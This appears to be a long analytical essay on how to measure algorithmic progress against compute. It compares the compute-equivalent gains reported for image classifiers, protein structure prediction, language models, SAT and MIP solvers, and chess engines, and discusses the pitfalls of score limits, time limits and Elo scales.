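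The count covers only the final training run, not the compute used to find good settings. EfficientNet's developers found its design with an automated search over possible networks, which can use a great deal of compute, and the factor of 44 includes none of it. Without EfficientNet, the series would end at 25. The omission can also understate progress, because some innovations make networks easier to train and so reduce the number of failed attempts. Hernandez and Brown tried several times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, and couldn't get it to learn.

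Erdil and Besiroglu argue that retraining also misses improvements in software. An old network retrained years later uses modern compilers and GPU libraries, so it benefits from the same software improvements as the newer network.

The argument is not decisive because Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than training time, and a faster library performs the same operations sooner. As they acknowledge, their count leaves out such gains whether or not they retrain the old network. Erdil and Besiroglu also mostly count operations, so software is unlikely to explain much of the gap between their nine-month halving time and the 16 months from retraining. Their argument is stronger where a modern copy learns in fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown believe their copy of AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original, which would make the old network look more efficient and the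 saving smaller.

A measure in dollars does include software. In DawnBench, a contest to train networks cheaply, the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Dorner notes that the factor may be 88, because another early entry cost only $1,113. Both factors are far larger than the tenfold saving in operations that Hernandez and Brown found over four years at the same accuracy. But the fall in cost reflects newer chips, fuller use of those chips and lower cloud prices as well as better algorithms.

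## Scores with an upper limit: image accuracy and protein structure

Hernandez and Brown used a target that AlexNet had already reached, so they could count the compute AlexNet needed. Other conversions estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. When scores can't exceed 100, that estimate can be enormous or infinite, because the old method's curve flattens as it nears its limit.

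A hypothetical image classifier can never reach 85% accuracy. It scores 45% with one unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute halves its distance from 85%, so it scores 65% with 10 units, 75% with 100 and 80% with 1,000. If a new method scores 84% with 1,000 units, its compute-equivalent gain is about 210. If it scores 84.9%, the gain is about 440,000, which is 2,100 times as large, even though the extra 0.9 points could easily be luck. At 85% or above, the gain is infinite because the old classifier could not match that score with any amount of compute.

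In general, suppose the old method's error with compute C is E + A × C^(−b), where E is the part that extra compute can't remove. To bring the error down to e, it needs

C = (A / (e − E))^(1/b)

which grows without bound as e approaches E. The exponent makes the growth steep. With b = 0.15, halving the removable error takes about 100 times the compute.

An upper limit on scores doesn't distort the estimate if both methods share the limit and their curves are parallel, because the compute saving is then the same at every score. The estimate is less reliable when the new method has a higher limit than the old one, or when researchers have to guess where the old curve flattens.

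### Halving times at five levels of accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted model of image classification to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy falls. They measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's single best guess. AlexNet scores about 63%. The first two columns below come from their paper, and the third converts their halving times into yearly factors. The last column is calculated from their published coefficients, with the training data held at AlexNet's 1.28 million images.

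| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Yearly saving | Compute needed with 2012 methods, relative to AlexNet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold | 0.8 times |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.1-fold | 53 times |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold | 97,000 times |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold | 450 million times |
| 88% | 0.67 | 250,000-fold | No amount is enough |

The tenfold difference that Erdil and Besiroglu report between easy and hard targets depends entirely on the last row. The halving time shortens by less than a third as the target rises from 60% to 84%.

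The last row also has the least evidence behind it. The paper cites about 87% as the accuracy of recent top models trained without additional data, so even those fell short of 88%, and no network in 2012 came close. A yearly factor of 250,000 would compound to more than 10^37 over seven years, so at best it describes a brief period when the target comes within reach. The appendix doesn't give the method for computing the halving times, though the paper does warn elsewhere that the model may not extrapolate well far from the compute and data in its sample.

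The formula they fitted shows where the jump comes from. Ignoring random noise, it is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C rises with the logarithm of compute and D with the logarithm of the number of training images, and both also rise with the year to allow for better algorithms. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so accuracy can't exceed σ(D) however much compute a network uses. With AlexNet's number of training images and 2012 methods, that limit is 85.6%, which is just above a target of 84% but below one of 88%. At the fitted rate of improvement, the limit doesn't reach 88% until 2023.

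That rate is very uncertain. The yearly term in D is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so the limit may not have been rising at all. The faster halving at hard targets comes entirely from this term. If it were zero, the formula would give a halving time of about eight months at every accuracy below the limit. The interval for D's starting value puts the starting limit anywhere from 77% to 91%, so the data don't show whether a 2012 method could have reached 88% with enough compute.

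This also weakens one of Erdil and Besiroglu's explanations for why they found a halving time of nine months when Hernandez and Brown found 16. They argue that Hernandez and Brown understated progress by using AlexNet's accuracy, which was a low target. If Erdil and Besiroglu's model is right, the low target explains little of the gap, because their table gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level.

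### Protein structure: from 69 to 92

Thompson and colleagues report GDT_TS scores of 65, 69 and 92 for 2015 to 2021. In their regression on five systems, the score rises 6.7 points with each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate is constant, the 23-point rise from 69 to 92 corresponds to 3.4 tenfold increases, or about 2,700 times the compute.

On a straight line, gaining a point takes the same increase in compute at a score of 91 as at 70. A common alternative is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (100 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. A score of 69 becomes 0.80 and a score of 92 becomes 2.44, a difference of 1.64. If a tenfold increase in compute still raises scores around 60 by 6.7 points, it raises the log-odds by 0.28. At that rate, going from 69 to 92 takes 5.9 tenfold increases, or about 760,000 times the compute.

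The choice of 60 and the assumption that the limit is exactly 100 are both arbitrary, so the next table varies them. Its last column shows how each choice affects algorithms' log share if physical compute had grown 100-fold between the two systems, a figure invented for the example.

| Scale | Compute equivalent to the step from 69 to 92 | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2,700 times | 42% |
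| Log-odds, slope matched at 80, limit 100 | 8,400 times | 49% |
| Log-odds, slope matched at 60, limit 100 | 760,000 times | 66% |
| Log-odds, slope matched at 60, limit 99 | 1.4 million times | 67% |
| Log-odds, slope matched at 60, limit 95 | 120 million times | 75% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of progress in protein structure prediction. The five systems used different methods, so the slope of 6.7 combines the effects of better algorithms and extra compute and isn't the curve of any single older method.

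Thompson and colleagues do have data on a single method. The group behind Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein structures on tens of thousands of distributed computers, tested its method with increasing amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase added 0.3 points for the hardest proteins, 0.8 for those of medium difficulty and 0.6 for the easiest. The paper's text gives gains ten times as large as those in its table, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. At 0.3 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 23 points would take 77 tenfold increases, an effectively infinite amount of compute. Even at the text's 3 points, the same gain would take about 46 million times the compute.

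### Corrections and their costs

Log-odds matter here only when the old method's curve stops short of the new method's score and someone has to extend it. If researchers have measured both curves at that score, rescaling doesn't change the compute saving. A straight line in log-odds is often a more sensible guess than a straight line in points, because it can't pass 100. But it also implies that the old method can get arbitrarily close to 100 with enough compute. If the old method levels off at 85, the line will give a large but finite saving at a higher score, even though no amount of compute would get it there.

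Converting scores to log-odds has less effect on each factor's share of the gain if both sets of shares are calculated from the same fitted curve. Erdil and Besiroglu's Shapley shares barely change after the conversion.

Another correction is to subtract the error that no method could remove and convert only the rest. Researchers then need to know how much of the error is irreducible, and that amount matters most when scores are near the limit.

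ImageNet's labels are one source of such error. Some photographs have the wrong label, and others show several objects although only one label counts as correct. Top-5 accuracy, the measure Hernandez and Brown used, reduces the second problem because a network can name several of the objects. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that always identified the object correctly would score about 95%. An improvement from 88% to 90% would then remove two of seven avoidable percentage points of error, rather than two of twelve. With the compute exponent of 0.154 from Erdil and Besiroglu's fit, that improvement is equivalent to 3.3 times the compute if the labels are perfect and 8.9 times if 5% are wrong. A new fit that allowed for bad labels would probably have a larger exponent and so narrow this difference. A network could also score above 95%, because it can learn to repeat mistakes that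 also appear in its training labels.

In protein structure, two measurements of the same molecule don't agree perfectly either. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, compared measured structures of proteins that had formed more than one type of crystal, scoring one structure as if it were a prediction of the other. The lowest score for each protein was above 95, and the averages of these lowest scores mostly fell between 98.9 and 99.5. A sensible upper limit for predictions is therefore slightly below 100, though a limit near 99 changes the conversion far less than a limit of 95 would. The comparison may overstate the agreement between measurements, because it left out segments of a protein that had changed shape dramatically.

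Li and colleagues also estimated how much a prediction's score varies because the protein itself is flexible. The standard deviation was at most 0.3 points for structures measured with X-rays and at most 1.23 for those measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, which usually examines proteins in solution. On the log-odds scale matched at 60, an error of 1.23 points changes the compute equivalent by a factor of about 1.5 at a score of 60 and about 4 at a score of 92. Averaging over many proteins reduces this random error but doesn't change the upper limit on scores.

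Language model loss has a lower limit, which is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues set this limit to zero in their main fits, which is harmless at high losses but can matter a lot at low ones.

Suppose a language model's loss falls from 2.3 to 1.9. With no floor and the exponent of about 1/20 that Ho and colleagues estimate for compute, the improvement is equivalent to using about 46 times the compute. If the curve has a floor but keeps the same slope at a loss of 3, the equivalent is about 135 times the compute for a floor of 1 and about 1,000 times for a floor of 1.5. The multiple rises with the floor because the same improvement eliminates a larger share of the loss above it.

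Ho and colleagues tested their choice in an appendix by adding a floor to the model and refitting it. The doubling time for effective compute was 8.8 months (95% interval 4.2 to 18.7), close to the 8.4 months of the main fit. This doesn't show how a realistic floor would change the estimate, because the refitted model again put the floor at roughly zero, apart from small adjustments for two of the three text collections.

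A better reason to expect the doubling time to stay about the same is that their model calculates it from ratios between the effects of time and the effects of model size and data. A higher floor makes all of these effects look larger relative to the removable loss, so much of the change cancels. The floor is a property of the text and is the same for old and new models, which is the harmless case of a shared limit. The change doesn't cancel when someone converts a single drop in loss into compute, as in the example above.

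The simplest precaution is to choose a target in the middle of the old method's range, where researchers have measured its curve or need to extend it only slightly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's table, moving the target from 60% to 80% shortens the halving time by only 13%. The range ends at the old method's own limit, so the hypothetical classifier at the start of this section is near the top of its range at 84%, even though the scale goes to 100%.

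A mid-range target has drawbacks too. Like AlexNet's score, it misses improvements that matter only at higher scores. A target that was demanding for one generation of systems also becomes trivial for the next. And a mid-range target doesn't remove the noise in comparing only a few systems. Ho and colleagues tried matching individual language models and got doubling times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, 5.9 for GPT-2's and 6.9 for Gopher's. Gopher's was by far the hardest target, yet its doubling time lies between the other two. The ranges of loss for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so the limit can't explain why their results differ.

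### When the multiplier really is infinite

An enormous multiplier can be correct. If an older method levels off at 85%, no amount of compute will take it to 88%, and an analyst who lowers the multiplier to something more moderate would be hiding a real advantage of the new method. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly say that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match the best recent ones.

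An infinite multiplier means that something other than compute limits the old method. In the fitted formula, the limit comes from data. About 28 times as many images would raise the limit for 2012 methods from 85.6% to 88%. With 1,000 times as many images, those methods would reach 88% with about 80 million times AlexNet's compute. Both figures are far outside the range tried in 2012, so they are not reliable predictions for real networks. But they show that the multiplier is infinite only because the calculation holds the number of images fixed. A comparison that lets data grow with compute can give a finite answer for the same two methods and score.

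Even a correct infinite multiplier can't be averaged with multipliers from the middle of the scale, because it makes both the arithmetic and geometric means infinite. Very large finite values also distort these means. The five yearly factors in Erdil and Besiroglu's table have an arithmetic mean of about 50,000 and a geometric mean of about 32. Averaging the five halving times and converting the result to a yearly factor gives 4.4. Without the 88% row, all three methods give about 3.5.

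Averaging the first four rows is reasonable because they show roughly the same thing, a steady fall in the compute needed to reach scores below the old method's limit. In the fifth, the score crosses that limit. In such a case, it is useful to report the highest score the old method can reach, how much data it had, and a lower bound on the compute saved at that score.

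## Old and new solvers run on old and new machines

A solver either finishes a problem or doesn't, so researchers can compare running times without choosing a scale for scores or guessing where a curve flattens. Some old solvers and computers also still work, so researchers can run old and new software on old and new machines. The four combinations show how much faster the new software is on the same machine, and how much faster the new machine runs the same software.

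SAT (satisfiability) solvers take a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and either find values that make the whole formula true or prove that none exist. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible combinations, far too many to try one by one. Modern solvers therefore add a rule whenever some choices lead to a contradiction, which excludes the combination responsible.

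Linear programming (LP) finds the lowest cost or highest profit when the goal and the constraints are all linear, as in planning shipments from warehouses with limited stock. In mixed-integer programming (MIP), some unknowns must be whole numbers, for example because a company can't open half a warehouse. A MIP solver usually starts by ignoring that rule and solving the resulting LP, which gives a limit on how good any answer can be. It then splits the problem into branches, such as one with a warehouse open and one with it closed, and discards any branch that can't beat the best answer so far. No known method solves every MIP quickly, but according to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers in the late 1990s were routinely solving real ones with thousands of variables.

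### A tie between software and hardware

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor to old solvers on a 2019 computer. The new solvers date from 2016 to 2019 and the old ones from 1996 to 2003. The study also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. In the table below, a problem counts as solved if at least one of the three solvers in the group solved it.

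| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

The two teams each solved 124 problems. The new solvers on the old machine did slightly better individually, solving 94 problems on average against 80 for the old solvers on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

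The new solvers solve 37 more problems than the old ones on the old machine and 74 more on the new one. Software therefore accounts for a third or two-thirds of the total gain of 111, depending on whether we add it before or after the new hardware. The 74 might have been larger if the new solvers hadn't solved nearly all 200 problems.

Some of this may be adaptation to bigger computers, the effect Christiano wanted to isolate in chess. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 SAT competition, solved more problems than any other solver on the new machine (195) but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one (77). Glucose, from 2016, solved 188 on the new machine and 106 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19 did poorly on the old machine partly because it is strongly tuned for modern hardware.

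The tie doesn't give a speedup factor, because the count records only whether a solver finished within 900 seconds. Cutting a problem's running time from 901 seconds to 899 adds one to the count, but cutting it from 800 to 8 adds nothing. If the new machine ran every old solver h times as fast as the old machine did, the old solvers would need a time limit of 900 × h seconds on the old machine to solve 124 problems, compared with 900 seconds for the new solvers. The software saving at that level of performance would then equal h, but we can't tell from the contest whether h is 10 or 50.

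A single h may not exist. One old solver, siege, solved 37 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, but another, Grasp, improved only from 73 to 76.

The result also depends on the choice of problems and solvers. Fichte and colleagues rejected an older set of problems because Glucose solved almost all of them in under a second, and they avoided recent competition problems partly because some were too large for the old machine. They also excluded three earlier-generation solvers from the old team. The best of these solved fewer than 20 problems on the 2019 machine, so a team of those three would have lost badly to the new software.

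### Ninefold for LP and 50-fold for MIP

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured running times instead of counting solved problems. The researchers couldn't test all four combinations of old and new solvers and machines because no current solver would run on the old 32-bit computers. They measured progress in software by running old and new solvers on the same modern computer. To measure progress in hardware, they ran the same old code on that computer and on an 870 MHz machine from around 2000.

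The hardware factor was about 20. In one of the two tests, 16 network-flow problems took an average of 1,146 seconds on the old machine and 56 on the new one. A table in Koch and colleagues' slides shows that the new machine's average rose to 121 seconds when another program kept its cores busy, which lowers the hardware factor to 9.5. The two processors' clock speeds differ by a factor of only four or five, so clock speed would be a poor guide to h in the SAT contest too.

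To measure software progress, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest solver for each problem from each period. This gave the ninefold speedup for LP and the 50-fold speedup for MIP. Multiplying these by the hardware factor gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000.

The choice of average matters because speedups vary widely between problems. Koch and colleagues list nine MIP problems on which new software on the new machine was from 33 to almost 44,000 times as fast as old software on the old machine. The median speedup is 209, the geometric mean is about 570 and the arithmetic mean is about 6,800. Two problems account for more than 90% of the arithmetic mean.

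For their main results, Koch and colleagues averaged running times using a shifted geometric mean. In a geometric mean, halving a running time has the same effect whether the problem takes a minute or a day. The shift adds a constant, here one second, to every running time before averaging, so differences between very short times have little influence.

Some of the 50-fold speedup credited to software comes from hardware. The old MIP solvers used one processor core, while Koch and colleagues ran the new ones on one core and on eight and kept the faster time. The hardware tests used a single-core program, so any speedup from the other seven cores counts as software progress. Developers have also tuned their solvers on these public test problems, and Koch and colleagues say this may exaggerate progress.

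Graphics processors (GPUs) will make algorithmic and hardware progress even harder to separate, because a solver designed for them could not run on a machine from 2001. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs, but *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents an LP solver designed for them.

### Problems the old solvers never finished

The factor of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 MIP problems that both old and new solvers finished within 24 hours. It leaves out the largest gains, which were on problems that only the new solvers finished. Of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard test collection, the old solvers couldn't finish 149 (62%) in a day even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve those 149.

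One way to include them is to treat the old solver as having finished exactly at the time limit. Since 24 hours is about 830 times as long as 104 seconds, this would give an 830-fold speedup for the 149 problems. Koch and colleagues call that figure misleading because it depends on the chosen limit. Some benchmarks also penalize a failed run by counting it as 10 or 100 times the limit. Koch and colleagues calculated the apparent speedup on MIPLIB 2017 under several of these rules.

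| Time charged for an unfinished problem | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The penalised figures aren't speedups, because the penalties are arbitrary. The unpenalised ones are more useful than Koch and colleagues suggest. An unfinished run would have taken at least as long as the time limit, so the average speedup on these problems is at least about 335. The factor of 50 applies to the easier problems that both generations could finish. But the selection of problems favours the new solvers, because Koch and colleagues removed any that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours.

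Time limits affect the LP result much less. Old and new solvers both finished 56 of the 60 LP problems, and the old ones could have solved the rest with enough time and memory. The true difference between LP and MIP is therefore probably larger than the measured difference between nine for LP and 50 for MIP.

The same effect appears between consecutive releases of one solver. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) reports that version 8.0 of SCIP, a MIP solver, was 17% faster than version 7.0 on the whole test set but only 12% faster on the problems that both versions solved.

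Published totals may also differ partly because they use different rules for unfinished problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speedup of MIP solvers and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Multiplying the table's smallest and largest entries by the hardware factor of 20 gives 740 and 162,500, which covers much of that range even though the solvers are the same in both cases.

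Estimates of software progress alone differ even more. A 50-fold speedup in 20 years means solver speed doubled about every three and a half years. Hernandez and Brown cite a MIP benchmark on which speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software between 1991 and 2015 and one of about 570,000-fold from hardware between 1993 and 2015.

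One reason is that the longer series include the 1990s. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a chart of commercial MIP solvers in which one version was almost ten times as fast as the version before it. That version introduced cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

Estimates for the same solver over the same years also depend on the method of comparison. One study that Koch and colleagues summarise compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, and found a 68-fold speedup. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) uses speedups between successive versions over those 16 years and reports that speed roughly doubled every year, which would compound to about 65,000-fold.

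A likely explanation is that the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, so the direct comparison misses most of the gain. Successive versions are closer in speed, so the limit hides less of the gain from one to the next. But each step in the compounded figure may average over a different set of solvable problems, so the product may not equal the speedup on any one set.

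A performance profile plots, for each solver, the percentage of problems it finished within a given multiple of the fastest solver's time, rather than reducing the results to a single average. *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* applies the method to seven LP solvers. A solver that fails on some problems never reaches 100%, so the plot shows its failures.

### Larger and harder problems

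Leaving out the hardest problems matters because their solving times tend to fall the most. Grace compared the best times on the same SAT problems in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. Running times fell by 9% a year for problems that initially took less than a second, 14% for those that took between one and 100 seconds, and 24% for those that took longer. Overall, they fell by 19% a year. Like Koch and colleagues, Grace left unfinished problems out of these averages.

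Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied the effect of problem size by counting operations instead of timing programs. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each for a single problem, from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. If the old algorithm needs n² operations for an input of size n and the new one needs n log₂ n, the new one reduces the number of operations by a factor of n / log₂ n. That factor is about 100 when n is a thousand, 50,000 when n is a million and 33 million when n is a billion. Such improvements are like scale-dependent innovations, except that the gain grows with problem size instead of compute.

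| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Algorithm families improved at such different rates that neither the median nor a single doubling time describes them well. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of the fast group replaced algorithms whose number of operations grew exponentially with problem size with ones whose operations grow more slowly.

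Sherry and Thompson's method would record little or none of the progress described above in SAT and MIP solvers. It considers only the worst case, and records no improvement when the old and new algorithms both take exponential time. Every known algorithm for SAT or MIP takes exponential time in the worst case, but solvers have become much faster on the problems people give them. The method also excludes gains from spreading the same work over several processors, though Koch and colleagues count some of these gains as software improvements.

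Across the fields that Grace examined, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Algorithms therefore contributed roughly a third of total progress at the low end of that range and half at the high end.

Grace's range is also a rough judgement across fields with different measures of progress, such as solving times, chess ratings and the number of digits in factored numbers. Grace warns that fields often attract attention because they improved quickly. In one collection of SAT results, chosen to illustrate fast progress, the solving time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, on unknown hardware. The competition problems, where solving time fell by 19% a year, are probably a better guide to typical progress.

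### Running time and training compute

The 50-fold speedup for MIP resembles the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found when they matched AlexNet's accuracy, since both measure savings at a fixed score. But the MIP speedup recurs with every problem a user solves, while the AlexNet saving applies only to training, which a network's developers do once.

The closest equivalent to a solver speedup is the reduction in compute each time someone uses the trained network. EfficientNet-b0 needs about half as much compute per use as AlexNet. The rest of its 44-fold saving in training compute came from fewer passes through the training images. Over a network's lifetime, the combined saving on training and use is between 2-fold and 44-fold, and it gets closer to 2-fold as the network labels more images.

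The studies also measure the growth of compute differently. The hardware factor of 20 for solvers is the speedup of a single desktop computer over about two decades. The roughly millionfold growth in training compute that Ho and colleagues use for language models covers only nine years, but it includes more chips, longer training runs and larger budgets as well as faster hardware. Algorithms look more important relative to compute in solvers, where they contributed a factor of 50 against 20 from hardware, than in language models, partly because the solver study leaves out spending. A fair comparison would either count all the computation that people now devote to a MIP problem or, for language models, count only the improvement in a comparable machine.

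Seconds and operations aren't interchangeable, because a FLOP count doesn't capture gains such as more efficient use of memory. Converting a solver speedup into operations would require operation counts for the old and new solvers, and neither Koch and colleagues nor Fichte and colleagues report them.

A MIP solver must prove that its answer is the best possible, so measuring its progress avoids a difficulty with accuracy and perplexity, which are scores that can be rescaled. Problem difficulty takes the place of the target accuracy used for image classifiers. Sherry and Thompson exclude chess ratings partly because nobody can verify that a chess program's answers are optimal.

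Many users don't need the proof, though. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* shows a typical run in which the solver finds the best answer very quickly but takes much longer to prove that nothing better exists. Solvers may therefore have improved at these two tasks at different rates. Koch and colleagues timed the full proof, but time to a good answer would be closer to what a graded score measures.

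A runtime speedup can be compared with a training-compute saving as a compute-equivalent gain if both solvers ran on the same machine, used the same number of cores and reached the same result. The speedup is then how many times as fast a machine would have to be for the old solver to match the new one's runtime, provided that the faster machine speeds up every part of the work equally. The speedup should be reported with the problem set and time limit, just as a training saving should be with its target score.

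To meet that standard, the MIP study would need to include a comparison in which the new solvers run on one core. It would also need to report a figure for the problems that both generations finished and a lower bound for the whole benchmark. The AlexNet study would need to add the compute for running each network on a stated number of images to the compute for training it. Comparing the algorithmic share of progress in the two fields would also require defining compute growth the same way in both.

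## Chess engines and the Elo scale

A chess program can't prove that its move is the best one, as a MIP solver can with its answer, so researchers judge it by its Elo rating. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Conversely, a player who scores a fraction E leads by d = 400 log₁₀(E / (1 − E)) points. In a test from the forum thread *harware vs software advances*, the program Houdini 1.5 took 3,067.5 points from 3,200 games against the older Shredder 9, on equal hardware. That is 95.9% of the points, or a lead of 546.

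### What a rating difference depends on

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a group changes no prediction. For the same reason, ratings from groups that never play each other can't be compared. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that, for a chess program written by an AI agent, a rating of 1800 in the agent's own test matches is not equivalent to 1800 on an engine list or 1800 among humans, and that those two are not equivalent to each other.

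Two rating lists can rank the same engines in a different order. According to figures in the 2025 thread *Progress over the last 18 years*, the Swedish list SSDF puts Hiarcs 14 ahead of Deep Rybka 3 by 27 points, while the CCRL list puts Rybka 3 ahead of Hiarcs 14 by 68. The Swedish gap is within the margin of error, and the poster suspects that Hiarcs also benefited from its opening book, a stored collection of good first moves.

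Anyone who charts several decades has to join rating lists through programs that appear on both. In *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, a poster notes that Fritz 5.32 is 57 points weaker on a 200 MHz Pentium than on a faster K6-2, and adds 57 points to the ratings earned on the Pentium. An error in one join shifts all the earlier ratings. Thompson and colleagues' data also has such a join, because from 2006 their ratings come from a championship in which computers play only each other.

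The measured rating gap between two versions of an engine can also vary within a single scale. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, gained 631 points between versions 3 and 13 when its developers played versions against each other, but only 379 on the CCRL list, where it faces many other programs.

Draws compress Elo differences between top engines. A program that never loses to its rival leads by 191 points if it wins half the games and draws the rest, but by only 17 if it wins 5% and draws 95%. Stronger programs with more time per move tend to draw more often, so a lead measured in fast games usually shrinks in slow ones.

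A match at unequal speeds avoids much of this. The tester slows down the stronger program, or gives the weaker one more time, until each scores 50%. The ratio of their speeds is then the fixed-score saving, which needs no conversion from Elo but still depends on the level of play.

### What a doubling of compute is worth

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), LessWrong contributor Hippke tested how a modern chess engine would have played on old computers. Hippke ran 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8 against slower copies of itself and older engines, and limited the number of positions each could examine to simulate slower processors. Stockfish 8's Elo rating fell from about 3,400 to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, when it ran at the simulated speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. IBM had needed the supercomputer Deep Blue to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated the largest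 compute saving from better software at two to three orders of magnitude, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), gives the underlying numbers. The baseline is Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302, measured at about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then played it against a copy with half the time and kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in total. The table averages the results over groups of halvings and adds a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a 2013 engine.

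| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8, Elo per doubling | Houdini 3, Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 1 million | 24 (up to 17.5 million) | 86 (up to 4 million) |
| About 65,000 to 1 million | 101 | 135 |
| About 4,000 to 65,000 | 225 | 226 |

The individual steps are noisy. Stockfish gained 14 points from the last doubling, but that estimate is based on 100 games and has a margin of error of a few tens of points. The decline across the whole table is far too large to be noise. Each step also matches a program against a copy of itself, which may inflate the slopes, as it does in Stockfish's own tests.

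The Elo gain from a given increase in speed therefore can't be treated as constant across the history of chess. The Deep Blue team planned its hardware assuming a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Thompson and colleagues' figure was 242 points per tenfold increase, or 73 per doubling. For Stockfish 8, those rates are too low on a slow machine and too high on a fast one. Part of the difference between the two engines may come from tuning. Hippke explains that developers test most changes in very fast games, with a few million positions per move, and that nobody optimises for speeds below that.

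The follow-up estimates that Stockfish 8 could first have matched Kasparov on a home computer in 1997, rather than 1994, the earlier estimate. That looks too late given the follow-up's own figures. A 75 MHz Pentium, which the post dates to 1995, runs Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. It would examine about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move in the baseline games, enough for a rating near 2,977.

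### Old engines on new machines

The reverse experiment was also part of Christiano's prize, and Hippke first compared two versions of Stockfish. Version 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match version 13, from 2021. In the other direction, version 13 matched version 3 with about 27 times less compute, though that figure is based on only ten games. The two factors are close, so the two versions' curves look nearly parallel over these eight years and at these speeds.

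Good desktop processors became about 8 times faster in the same period, or three doublings. Software contributed five doublings of effective compute, which is 63% of the combined gain on a log scale.

Hippke attributes 50% to 70% of the progress to software and 30% to 50% to hardware. I think this overstates hardware's share. An eightfold speedup added 189 points to version 3's rating, and Hippke divided that by the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on the CCRL scale and 631 on Stockfish's own. But that gap compares the versions on equal hardware, so it includes only the software gain. Total progress is the sum of both gains, which lowers hardware's share to 33% on the CCRL scale and 23% on Stockfish's.

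The same two versions can be used to check a method of converting Elo into compute. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for studying research output, uses a rule based on Stockfish's speed tests, in which a gap of ΔE points equals a software saving of exp(ΔE / 142.987), or one doubling for every 99 points. The rule gives a 14-fold saving for the CCRL gap and an 83-fold saving for the developers' gap, compared with a measured saving of 32-fold.

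Older engines are harder to test. Christiano had suggested Fritz, the 1995 champion, but it had no interface that modern testing software could use, so Hippke chose Rebel 6, a strong commercial program of the 1990s. Stockfish won all of the first 1,000 games. The Elo formula gives an infinite rating gap for a score of 100%, so Hippke could conclude only that the gap was large. In a longer run of 1,911 games on rented servers, Rebel drew 18 and won none, from which Hippke estimated a gap of 941 ± 63 Elo points.

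Stockfish 13 is rated 3630 at that speed, which puts Rebel at 2689 on a modern machine. Rebel was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996, so roughly 200 times the compute raised its rating by 274 points, or 36 points per doubling. The 274 points are 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one, which leaves 77% for software.

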